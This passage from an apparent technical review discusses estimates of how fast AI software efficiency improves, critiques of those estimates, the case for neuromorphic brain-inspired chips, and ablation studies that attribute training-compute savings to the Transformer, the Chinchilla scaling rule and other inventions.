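Whitfill tested the effect using simulated models with the same dates and dataset sizes as the real ones. When true progress was 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between dataset size and software quality reduced the estimate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%. The size of the error depends on how much laboratories differ, which he had to assume.

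Some evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. Ho and colleagues estimated β at about 0.04, but experiments that vary the amount of text and keep the software fixed give about 0.37. If selection explains the whole difference, Ho and colleagues overstated the growth rate about ninefold. Because the growth rate is an exponent, correcting it would reduce 2.7× a year to about 1.1×, and the compute requirement would halve every six years instead of every eight months. With Hoffmann and colleagues' published β of 0.28, the overstatement would be sevenfold.

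If that were right, it would nearly refute the claim that software and compute contribute equally. But Whitfill calls it "very much a first-pass argument", because the two estimates of β could differ for many other reasons. One possible reason, which Ho and colleagues suggest, is that about 80% of the models in their data with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, a range in which scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes. The criticism therefore makes the estimate much less certain without showing that 1.1× is closer to the truth. Experiments that assign methods and compute budgets directly would avoid the problem.

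### How the two methods go wrong

Researchers estimate the rate of software progress in two main ways. The simpler is to choose a capability level and find each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. They then plot these models' training compute against their release dates and fit a line, whose slope gives the rate.

This is easy to understand and assumes little, but each line often runs through only a few models, so one inefficient model at the start makes later progress look much too fast. Ho gives an extreme example in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year, and software clearly did not improve at that rate.

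Errors in the compute figures also affect the result more than usual, because the method selects the models that used the least compute. If someone underestimates a model's compute, that model may determine the trend for its capability level.

The other method, which Ho and colleagues used for text, fits a formula to all the models at once. It doesn't depend on a single performance target, and it can use data from models that never needed the least compute to reach any given level of performance. But *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that the method needs a lot of good data, which is scarce, and assumes a particular form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right. Most versions also assume that an innovation reduces the compute needed by the same proportion at every scale, although some innovations save more at larger scales.

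Both methods require figures for how much compute went into each model, which most leading developers no longer publish. Both also measure capability by test results. If developers train their models specifically for popular tests, progress on those tests will overstate progress on other work.

### Newer estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tackled the problem that any one test is useful only for a few years. Old models score zero on a hard test and new models score nearly 100% on an easy one, so neither test can compare them. The team combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests with this formula:

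score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Each model has one capability value, and each test has its own difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Because many models have scores on several of the same tests, the fit can place all the models on one scale, even those with no test in common.

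The team then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The number k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the software. To estimate k separately from b, the team needed models of different sizes built with the same methods and data. They found three suitable families of four models each, all from Meta's Llama series. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement as a year's rise in b from compute alone, a developer would have needed about 6 times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)).

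This result gives the view some of its best support. The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year, so software's 0.297 units account for about 54% of the rise. But the data are consistent with anything from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so software's share could be as low as 18% or as high as 91%.

Most of that uncertainty comes from k, which was estimated from only 12 models. Software progress is 4× a year using the value of k from the Llama 2 family and 20× using the value from Llama 3.1, and the team could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. The full range is 1× to 50× a year. When the team tracked the models with the best software at each date, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9× a year.

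Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses the simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. He measured capability by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used tests, and fitted a separate line at every fifth point on the index. The median rate was 16× a year. An average weighted toward the levels Scher trusted most was 57×, which he rounds to 60×.

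The weighted average of 57× is higher than the median of 16× largely because of one level, 45 points on the index. The slope at that level implies a reduction of 30,000× a year, based on models released over about seven months. Without it, the weighted average falls to about 25×. The median is therefore a better summary of these data, although 16× is still much faster than the 2024 estimate.

Two of Alibaba's Qwen models show how quickly developers can catch up. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and performed better. However, it costs users more to run because it writes many more tokens before answering, which offsets part of the saving in training compute.

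Scher includes distilled models because he is measuring catch-up progress, so his 16–60× estimate is not directly comparable to the 5× growth in compute for the largest training runs.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of running models rather than training them. They collected price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on a test. Comparing only prices per token is a common error, because a model with a lower price per token can still cost more if it uses many more tokens. For the most cost-effective models, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on a test of graduate-level science questions and 11.7 a year on competition mathematics.

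Prices can also fall because companies accept lower profits or hardware gets cheaper. To limit the effect of profits, the team looked separately at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. Their prices fell about 4.6× a year on the science test and 4.7× on mathematics. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, the team attributed a decline of about 3× a year to software.

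The hardware adjustment contains a small inconsistency. The team treats Rahman's estimate as a 30% annual fall in cost, so it divides by about 1.43. But a 1.3× gain in performance per dollar reduces cost by only 23%, and dividing by 1.3 gives about 3.5×. The choice of models affects the result much more. When the team included all open-weight models, not only the most cost-effective ones, prices on the science test fell 1.2× a year, less than the hardware gain alone.

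This 3× is similar to the 2024 estimate, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that one concerns training and the other running models, and argues that they have different causes. For example, training a small model for longer raises training compute but lowers the price of using the model.

Finally, Ho and Arden Berg estimated in August 2025 how much compute reasoning models save. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes the improvement they found as being as big as the Transformer, at least on some tests. According to Ho's later newsletter, the gain from early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests was equivalent to roughly ten times as much training compute. This was a single jump, not an annual rate. If such jumps happen every few years, an estimate that covers only the year around one will look unusually high.

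The table sets out what each study measured. To make comparison easier, it converts halving times into annual rates.

| Study | What became cheaper | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training an image classifier to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7× a year | Not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training an image classifier to a given performance | 2.5× a year | 1.4–8× |
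| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training a language model to a given error, 2012–2023 | 2.7× a year | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training a model to a given capability across 38 tests | 6× a year | 1–50× |
| Scher | Training the cheapest model that reaches an existing capability, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× a year | 2–200× (Scher's forecast for the next year) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running an open-weight model at a given test score, after hardware gains, 2024–2025 | 3× a year | 1.5–6.8× (science test) |
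| Ho and Berg | Training to a given test score with reasoning methods | 10×, once | Not given |

The 2025 estimate from Ho and colleagues bears most directly on whether software contributes as much as compute. It tracks the most capable models across many kinds of task, excluding those known to have learned from stronger models. Its central value slightly favours the view, but its range is too wide to settle the question.

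### Ho's best guess of 10× a year

Ho's best guess in his February 2026 newsletter was 10× a year for all of training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He added that his answer might change from day to day.

Ho expects fast progress mainly because several approaches, each with different faults, all suggest a gain of several times a year. He also compares two OpenAI models trained with the same amount of compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the difference implies software progress of about 2–5× a year.

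People inside AI companies report similar rates, though their figures are hard to check. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that the rate was about 4× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this figure may count some gains twice. For example, a company might buy more chips, find that they sit idle more often, and fix this with better engineering. The company may count the fix as software progress, but an outside observer has already counted the extra chips as growth in compute.

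Most estimates also miss at least part of the gain from post-training. Anthropic has informally estimated post-training progress at 3× a year, without explaining how it reached this figure. Multiplying this by 3× for pre-training would give 9×, which is close to Ho's guess, but both numbers are too uncertain for their agreement to be strong evidence.

Ho has several reasons to distrust his own figure. The intervals around the published estimates together span about 1.1× to 300× a year. With updated data, his 2024 result has an interval of 1.5× to 64×, far wider than the original. He also accepts that Whitfill's criticism may be "quite a devastating rebuttal" of the 2024 study.

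He also doubts that a rate of 10× a year is believable over a longer period. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 came out almost six years apart. At that rate, V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are not very different. Ho suspects that much of the measured gain comes from better training data and a few older inventions that save more compute as budgets grow.

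Later work has not narrowed the range. Epoch AI's publications on software progress between April and September 2026 address other questions, such as whether companies behind the frontier can catch up and how much AI already helps with programming. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, still relies on the 8.4-month halving time and the 3× figure from inference prices. *The Closing Window* (2026), which considers how governments might restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3× to 60× a year. The high catch-up figures are relevant for that purpose because they indicate how soon more people could afford to train a dangerous model.

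## The view that brain-inspired chips are the next source of gains

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. A conventional chip keeps its processor and memory apart, so every calculation involves moving data between them, which can take a large share of the energy. Riaz (2026) explains in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* that the brain avoids this because the strength of each connection both stores information and acts on the signals that pass through. Supporters of neuromorphic hardware infer that chips organised more like the brain could do the same work with far less energy.

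### Mead's proposal of 1990

In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), the engineer Carver Mead compared how much energy brains and computers use per operation. A microprocessor of the time performed about 10 million operations a second on 1 watt, so each used about 10^-7 joules. For the brain, he counted each signal arriving at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, as one operation, which gave about 10^16 a second. The brain runs on a few watts, so each operation used about 10^-16 joules, roughly a billion times less than in the microprocessor.

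Switching one transistor took only a millionth of the energy of a digital operation, so the transistors themselves did not explain the gap. Mead traced a factor of 100 to the wires, which take far more energy to charge than the transistors they connect. The remaining factor of 10,000 came from the number of transistors that had to switch for one operation.

More local designs, with shorter wires, could recover much of the first factor. Mead's group had already built digital chips that way, cutting power use 10- to 100-fold. He proposed recovering the second by using the physics of the circuit to do arithmetic. For example, currents that flow into the same wire add up, so a wire can perform addition without logic circuits. He called systems built on such principles neuromorphic.

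One of Mead's examples was a silicon retina, a grid of light sensors in which resistors link each point to its six neighbours. The voltage at each point settles at a weighted average of the light nearby, and the chip outputs the difference between each sensor's reading and that average, which makes edges stand out. Mead estimated that such chips used about 10^-11 joules per operation, 10,000 times less than a digital design but 100,000 times more than the brain.

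Mead expected digital chips to improve only another hundredfold, to 10^-9 joules per operation, before transistors became too small to work. At that limit, a computer would need 10 megawatts to match one brain. The forecast was much too pessimistic. At the peak efficiency Rahman gives for Nvidia's H100, each 16-bit operation uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules, roughly 1/1,400 of Mead's limit. The comparison is rough because his operations were not the same as 16-bit multiplications. Even so, conventional engineering has already delivered a large part of the energy saving he hoped to get from analogue circuits.

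Data transfer has sped up much less than arithmetic. *SpiNNaker2* (Gonzalez, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that peak arithmetic speed has grown about 60,000-fold every 20 years since the 1990s, while memory bandwidth has grown 100-fold and bandwidth between chips 30-fold. The modern argument for neuromorphic chips therefore rests more on data movement than on arithmetic.

### A spiking neuron, step by step

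A unit in an ordinary neural network passes on a number every time the network runs. A biological neuron accumulates input and sends a brief pulse, or spike, once it has received enough. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is a simple model of this behaviour:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R × I

V is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, and V_rest is its value when there is no input. I is the incoming current and R is the membrane's resistance, so R × I is the push from the input. The term −(V − V_rest) is the leak, which pulls V back towards V_rest more strongly the further V is from it. The time constant τ sets how quickly V changes. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and V drops to a reset value.

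Suppose that the neuron rests and resets at −70 millivolts (mV), has its threshold at −50 mV and has a time constant of 10 milliseconds (ms). A steady input pushes with R × I = 30 mV. A chip that updates the neuron every 2 ms adds 2/10 of the right-hand side of the equation each time:

| Time | Voltage | Input minus leak | Change in the next 2 ms | New voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | −70.0 mV | 30.0 mV | +6.0 mV | −64.0 mV |
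| 2 ms | −64.0 mV | 24.0 mV | +4.8 mV | −59.2 mV |
| 4 ms | −59.2 mV | 19.2 mV | +3.8 mV | −55.4 mV |
| 6 ms | −55.4 mV | 15.4 mV | +3.1 mV | −52.3 mV |
| 8 ms | −52.3 mV | 12.3 mV | +2.5 mV | −49.8 mV: spike, then reset to −70 mV |

The neuron fires after 10 ms and starts again. Solving the equation exactly gives 11 ms, and shorter time steps would come closer to that. If the input had stopped at 6 ms, the voltage would have leaked away and the neuron would not have fired. An input half as strong would never make the neuron fire, because the voltage would level off at −55 mV.

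The model copies the way a neuron combines signals over time and sends none of its own until they add up to enough. It leaves out the branching shape of real neurons and the chemistry of their synapses. Some of these omissions are deliberate. *Živčne procesne enote*, a 2026 article in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, argues that imitating the brain's signalling molecules is pointless when silicon can work about a thousand times faster.

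### Computing only when a spike arrives

A chip running a network of such neurons can leave most of its circuits idle most of the time. Oliver Rhodes of the University of Manchester explains in an interview, *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026), that a spike triggers work in the neurons that receive it, and that processors sleep when no spikes come in. Engineers call this event-driven processing.

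In a layer of 1,000 neurons, each connected to all 1,000 neurons in the next layer, a chip that processes every connection does a million multiplications in one pass, including those where the input is zero. If only 20 neurons fire, an event-driven chip handles 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 connections. Because a spike is all or nothing, the chip can add each connection's weight to the receiving neuron's input instead of multiplying. But a spiking network usually needs many time steps to process one input. If this one takes 50 steps, with 20 neurons firing at each, it also handles a million connections, and its remaining advantage is that additions take less energy than multiplications.

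In SpiNNaker2, a chip from Dresden University of Technology and the University of Manchester, when a neuron fires, its core sends out a small packet with a 32-bit number that identifies the neuron. Routers copy the packet to every core that needs it. Each receiving core wakes up, looks up the relevant weights and adds them. According to Gonzalez and colleagues, the cores still update the neurons' voltages at regular intervals, so they do some work even when no neuron fires.

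Spiking brain-inspired chips copy the brain's sparse, unsynchronised signalling, but not its wiring. Each neuron in the brain has its own fibre, whereas thousands of artificial neurons share a few links and must attach an address to every spike. If most neurons fire at every step, the addresses add so much data that ordinary dense processing is more efficient.

Brains also keep their wiring short. Mead calculated how quickly the number of wires must fall with length to keep a large brain from being mostly wire. If the number falls in inverse proportion to the square of the length, the wiring each neuron needs grows only with the logarithm of the brain's width, so a brain 1,000 times as wide needs about 7 more units of wiring per neuron. If it falls only in inverse proportion to the length, the wiring per neuron grows about 1,000-fold. Large neuromorphic machines follow a similar plan. In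 eeNews Europe's *Review looks at roadmap for neuromorphic computing at scale*, Gert Cauwenberghs of the University of California, San Diego, compares the dense connections inside each core to the brain's grey matter and the sparse links between cores to its white matter.

### Memory beside the processor, and arithmetic inside it

Most neuromorphic chips divide their memory among many small cores, so that each core stores the weights it needs close by. *Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker 2 Neuromorphic Chip* (2023) reports that each of SpiNNaker2's 152 cores has 128 kilobytes of memory, a quarter of which usually holds the program. Together the cores have 19 megabytes, enough for 19 million 8-bit weights if nothing else needed the space, while Chinchilla has 70 billion weights. A network too large for the cores' memory must either spread over many chips or use the 2 gigabytes of ordinary memory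 attached to each chip, which brings back some of the traffic that the design was meant to avoid.

Giving each core its own memory copies the brain's distributed storage, but the core still has to fetch weights from that memory before it can use them. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) made this point about the first SpiNNaker, whose standard Arm processors kept much of the memory structure of a conventional computer.

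Analogue in-memory computing removes even that step. (Rhodes uses "in-memory computing" more loosely, for any design that keeps data close to where the chip uses it.) The usual layout is a crossbar, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a tiny memory device at each crossing. Each device stores a weight as its conductance, which is how easily it lets current through. The inputs arrive as voltages on the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through each device is its voltage multiplied by its conductance. By Kirchhoff's law, the currents flowing into a column add up.

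With inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens in the first column, the two currents are 2 and 3 microamperes. They add up to 5 microamperes in the column, which is the weighted sum that a neural network needs. Every column does this at the same time, so the grid multiplies the inputs by a whole matrix in one step without moving any weights.

A crossbar resembles a synapse more closely than a digital core does, because the same device stores a weight and applies it. It doesn't have to use spikes, so it can also run ordinary neural networks. But the devices vary, can leak, and are hard for manufacturers to combine with standard chips. An otherwise digital system also needs converters at the edges of each crossbar, which use energy and space.

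### The main spiking systems

IBM's TrueNorth (2014) showed early on how little power a spiking chip could use. According to The Ritz Herald's *Decoding the Brain*, it had a million neurons and 256 million synapses, used 65 milliwatts and is no longer in production.

Intel's Loihi 2 fits about as many neurons on a 31-square-millimetre research chip, according to AnandTech's *Intel Rolls Out New Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Chip*. The first Loihi used all-or-nothing spikes, as the brain does. A Loihi 2 spike can also carry a whole number, which makes calculations more precise with little added overhead, according to eeNews Europe's *Intel launches second generation neuromorphic chip on 4nm*. WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Introduces 2nd Gen Neuromorphic Research Chip* adds that users can program how its neurons behave. Both changes make the chip more useful for ordinary AI and less like a brain. In 2024,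 Intel assembled 1,152 Loihi 2 chips into Hala Point, a machine the size of a microwave oven.

The first SpiNNaker machine, at Manchester, has about a million cores and simulates spiking networks in real time. *SpiNNaker 2* (Mayr, Höppner and Furber, 2019) describes a planned successor with 10 million cores that would adjust its power to the network's activity and also run conventional neural networks. By 2024, its makers had produced more than 35,000 chips for a machine with about 5 million cores.

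| System | Size | Power | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | 1 million neurons, 256 million synapses | 0.065 W | Running networks at very low power |
| Loihi 2 | 1 million neurons, 120 million synapses | About 2.3 W (Hala Point's maximum divided by its chips) | Research on spiking networks and learning |
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion neurons, 128 billion synapses | Up to 2,600 W | Research on large-scale algorithms and scientific computing |
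| SpiNNaker | About 1 million cores, 1 billion neurons | 100,000 W | Simulating brains in real time |
| SpiNNaker2 | More than 35,000 chips, about 5 million cores | Not given for the whole machine | Simulating brains and event-based machine learning |

Heidelberg University's BrainScaleS systems are closer to Mead's original idea. Their analogue circuits behave like neurons, so the chip doesn't need to calculate each voltage step by step. *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) lists the first generation at 3.9 million neurons. A BrainScaleS-2 chip has only 512, but they run about a thousand times faster than biological neurons, so researchers can study slow processes such as learning in a short time. But the circuit largely fixes how a neuron behaves, while SpiNNaker2's users can change it in software.

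Intel claims that Hala Point can perform 20 quadrillion operations a second on conventional neural networks, at more than 15 trillion per second per watt. That efficiency is over ten times the H100's peak, although Intel counts 8-bit operations and Rahman counts 16-bit ones. According to a footnote, the test network processed random noise. Intel had also removed nine tenths of the network's connections, and only a tenth of its units were active.

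The figures suggest that Intel counted operations that the chips skipped. Hala Point can process at most 380 trillion synapses a second, far too few for 20 quadrillion operations a second. But with a tenth of the connections and a tenth of the units active, only 1% of the operations remain, or 200 trillion a second, which it can handle. On that reading, the machine performs about 0.15 trillion operations per second per watt, roughly a tenth of the H100's peak. Its advantage comes entirely from skipping operations, and would disappear on a network where most connections and units mattered.

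### The case for larger systems

Kudithipudi and colleagues argue that the field must now move from laboratory prototypes to systems that are large, fast and efficient enough for complex practical tasks. Several of the 23 authors design such systems, including SpiNNaker2 and the Loihi chips, so they have a stake in the conclusion.

Proponents of brain-inspired chips want larger systems that have more neurons but activate only a few neurons and connections at a time. The parts of these systems should communicate without a common clock. The systems should process information in levels, as the brain's visual system does, and rewire themselves as a task changes. They should also combine different kinds of processors and sensors, and track their own energy and memory. Some of these features could mature soon, while others need more research.

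The paper's boldest suggestion is that sparsity could make the scaling curve steeper, so that extra resources would improve a model more than they do now. This would make neuromorphic hardware a scale-dependent innovation. The paper presents this only as a possibility. It also concedes that conventional engineers could achieve the same optimisations without copying the brain, but holds that starting from evolution's solutions is quicker.

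Proponents compare the field's position with that of deep learning before AlexNet, whose success in 2012 depended on just two GPUs. A small neuromorphic system might produce a similar breakthrough and attract the money for larger ones. But AlexNet had a clear target in ImageNet, whereas neuromorphic researchers have not agreed on common tests. Their software is also immature, and a program written for one chip often won't run on another. The field also lacks a mathematical proof of advantage like the one that helped quantum computing attract billions of dollars.

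The paper says a "one-size-fits-all solution" is unlikely. A battery-powered sensor must react quickly on very little energy, while a brain simulation needs many neurons and detailed models of them. Researchers also don't yet know which features of the brain matter for which application, so settling on one design now would be premature. Experience at imec, a Belgian chip research centre, supports this. In IO+'s *The future of computing will not be solved by a faster chip* (2026), the engineer Paul Detterer says that imec's first spiking chips were very efficient but had few uses. Its newer designs therefore combine specialised circuits with flexible ones that use more energy.

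Because brain-inspired chip designs vary so much, no single one attracts investment on the scale that GPUs do. Gonzalez and colleagues describe how success with conventional neural networks pays for better GPUs, which make those networks more successful. By contrast, Kudithipudi and colleagues cite a forecast of $557 million for the entire neuromorphic chip market in 2026, about a twelfth of the estimated cost of xAI's Colossus.

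Many supporters therefore expect neuromorphic chips to supplement other hardware. Riaz thinks they will work alongside GPUs, and TechTarget's *Is neuromorphic computing the future of AI hardware?* considers them unlikely to replace GPUs in data centres. Craig Vineyard, who leads Sandia National Laboratories' work on Hala Point, proposes in the laboratory's *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia* that neuromorphic systems take over some of a supercomputer's tasks.

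### The 20-watt comparison

The brain runs on about 20 watts, so human intelligence is possible at that power in some physical system, but this doesn't mean that a chip organised like the brain would come close. Scaled up to the human brain's 86 billion neurons, Hala Point would draw up to about 194 kilowatts. It would also run 20 times faster than the brain, so at the brain's speed it might need about 10 kilowatts, still about 500 times the brain's power. It would have about 10 trillion synapses, while Monitor gives 100 to 1,000 trillion for the brain.

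Brains and data centres also do different work. A brain controls a body and interprets a constant stream of sights and sounds. A language model does neither, but it can write computer code faster than any person. Mead limited his own claim to problems such as vision and hearing, where the input is messy and a relative answer is enough. He noted that machines already did arithmetic easily.

A modern AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, but unlike a brain, it can serve many people. If it answered 50 people at once, each person's share would be 20 watts, about what a brain uses. Today's large models run on several chips, so the real figure could be much higher or lower, depending on the model and how many people share it.

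Processing inputs in batches also changes which hardware is more efficient. When Gonzalez and colleagues ran a small gesture-recognition network on SpiNNaker2, it used less energy per step than Nvidia's A100 GPU when each processed one input at a time. But SpiNNaker2's energy per input stayed the same when the team grouped inputs into batches. GPUs are designed for batches, which let them fetch each weight once and use it for many inputs. Neuromorphic chips are therefore more likely to save energy in a camera or a robot, which must respond to each event as it happens, than in a busy data centre.

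The brain looks even more efficient at learning. Running on 20 watts, it uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in 20 years. Training Grok 4 at the H100's peak efficiency would take about 99 million kilowatt-hours, as much as 28,000 brains use in that time, and real training runs fall well short of peak efficiency. But developers can copy a trained model as often as they like, while every person must learn from the beginning. The brain's figure also leaves out the millions of years of evolution that shaped it and the rest of the body that keeps it alive, which uses about four times as much energy as the brain.

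Even a very large energy saving would reduce the cost of computation only modestly. Running Colossus continuously at 300 megawatts would cost about $210 million a year if electricity cost 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Four years of electricity would cost about $840 million, compared with about $7 billion for the machine. Chips that cost the same and used no electricity would reduce the total by about 11%. The saving would be worth much more to a developer that had the money for more chips but could not get the power to run them.

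## What the measured software gains consist of

Ho and colleagues estimate that over roughly a decade to 2023, better software cut the compute needed to reach a given prediction error about 22,000-fold. That saving could come from many separate inventions, from one or two inventions whose advantage grew as training runs grew, or from better training text. Past results would look much the same in all three cases, but continued gains would require more inventions in the first, larger training runs in the second, and further improvements in training text in the third.

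### Removing inventions one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues, who compared LSTMs with Transformers, also tested individual inventions through ablation. They took a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87× |
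| AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the size of each parameter's adjustments, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order instead of the 2017 method | 1.44× |
| A newer activation function, which sets how strongly each unit responds to its input | 1.17× |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling | 1.09× |
| A newer schedule for the learning rate | Under 1.05× |

Multiplying such gains together overstates their combined effect. The team also built a "retro" Transformer with four older components put back at once. Multiplying the individual results predicted that it would need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. From an LSTM to a modern Transformer, multiplication gives a gain of 21.7× and direct comparison gives 7.9×. This is probably because designers choose components to suit each other, so an old component can do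 worse in a new model than it did in the old one. The size of the shortfall depends on the method, though. Lines fitted to many runs give the 1.33× and 7.9× figures, while single training curves give 2.7× and 5.9×.

The team then used estimates from other papers for three changes it had not tested: 3× for better datasets, 1.6× for better tokenisers (the programs that divide text into tokens), and 2× for the mixture of experts. This last design splits part of the network into many subnetworks and runs only a few of them for each token. Multiplied by the 7.9×, these estimates give about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

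The missing factor may consist of inventions that nobody ablated. A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argued along these lines, putting the number of innovations in the field at more than 40 and listing many from recent Chinese models. The reader estimates that one of them, the Muon optimiser, is worth about 2×. Hans Gundlach replied that most of the important items on such lists came after mid-2023, where the estimate he was trying to explain stops. Those items can't explain a gap in the earlier record, though they may well matter for progress since then.

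### Two changes that pay more at scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the rest by training LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitting a line to each:

L − 1.9 = A/C^α

L is the loss, C is training compute, and 1.9 is the team's figure for the error that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 14% of the LSTM's avoidable error and about 19% of either Transformer's.

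This small difference compounds as compute grows. When the retro Transformer gets 10 times as much compute, the LSTM needs 10^(0.089/0.067), or about 21 times as much, to match its performance, so the gap between them slightly more than doubles. The published fits put the gap at about 14× when the Transformer has 10^16 FLOP. The team's budget for 2023 is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a little over six tenfold steps higher, which multiplies the gap by about 100, to 1,400×. The paper's figure, calculated from unrounded exponents, is 1,309×.

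Part of the measured gain comes from the correction that Chinchilla introduced. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most extra compute into larger models, so that a tenfold increase in compute meant 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla rule, the same increase means 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the text. The two rules give about equally good models near 10^19 FLOP, but the newer rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at the 2023 budget and about 18 at 10^24 FLOP. These savings were calculated from the Chinchilla scaling law, without new training runs to check them.

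| Change | Compute saved at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Innovations that save the same proportion at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes thus account for 88% of the total. A saving of 3,360× is about 2.1× a year, compared with the 2.8× a year that the paper attributes to Ho and colleagues. On a log scale, it covers about four fifths of the 22,000×. The remaining factor of 6.5 could come from data, tokenisers, many small inventions or an error in the fitted slopes.

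For a developer with a budget of only 10^16 FLOP, however, the paper estimates that a decade of algorithmic progress brought a gain of perhaps 20×, less than the 32× that hardware would have delivered by doubling every two years.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The 352× figure is a prediction about LSTMs that nobody has trained. The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 budget. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives the study considerable weight, even though it reinterprets his own result. But he objects that the scale dependence might itself change with scale. For example, a gap that widens between 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP could stop widening at 10^20.

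The total is also very sensitive to the slopes. If the difference between the two exponents changes by up to 25% in either direction, and the lines still pass through the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860×. Revisions to the paper have also changed the total substantially. Ho, working from the first version, quoted more than 20,000× at 10^23 FLOP. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference gives 6,930× by 2023, and the November 2026 version gives half that. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule together accounted for most of the gain through these revisions and across the whole ±25% range, so their ranking is much more certain than the total.

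The slopes may differ partly because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and published little on how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both and found that LSTMs with a second layer did worse at every size, but they accept that better settings could narrow the gap. Similarly, researchers long thought plain gradient descent was unsuitable for Transformers, until others found settings that made it nearly as good as AdamW.

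Forethought reports that the paper's first version extrapolated a Transformer advantage of about 91× at the amount of compute used when it was introduced in 2017. Translation results published that year provide a rough outside check, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* uses them to estimate a smaller advantage of 20–50×. In one comparison, the smaller Transformer needed 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, and a rival of similar or lower quality needed 7.7 × 10^19. The two estimates needn't agree, because translation is a different task and the rivals were not plain LSTMs.

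The study may understate scale dependence because it treats the mixture of experts as worth 2× at any size. Forethought cites two later papers in which the advantage keeps growing with compute. Their estimates differ widely, with one giving 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20. Replacing the 2× with 7× would raise the total gain to about 12,000× and leave very little of it to inventions that help equally at every scale.

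The only other experiment aimed at this distinction, in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, provides weaker evidence. It added techniques one at a time to two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and trained each for 50,000 steps. Two techniques that it classes as compute-dependent made the smaller model worse. Sparse attention, which relates each token to only some of the earlier ones, had a compute-equivalent gain of 0.52, meaning that the model needed nearly twice the compute. In the larger model the figure rose to 0.96. This improvement with size is consistent with compute dependence, but neither technique beat the baseline in either model, so the experiment doesn't show that they become beneficial at larger scales.

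The results for techniques classed as compute-independent fit the label poorly. Three of them together saved 3.5× in the smaller model and 1.8× in the larger. The comparison covers only two model sizes and the training runs were unfinished, so the difference could have many causes. If the decline is real, these gains also depend on scale and shrink as models grow.

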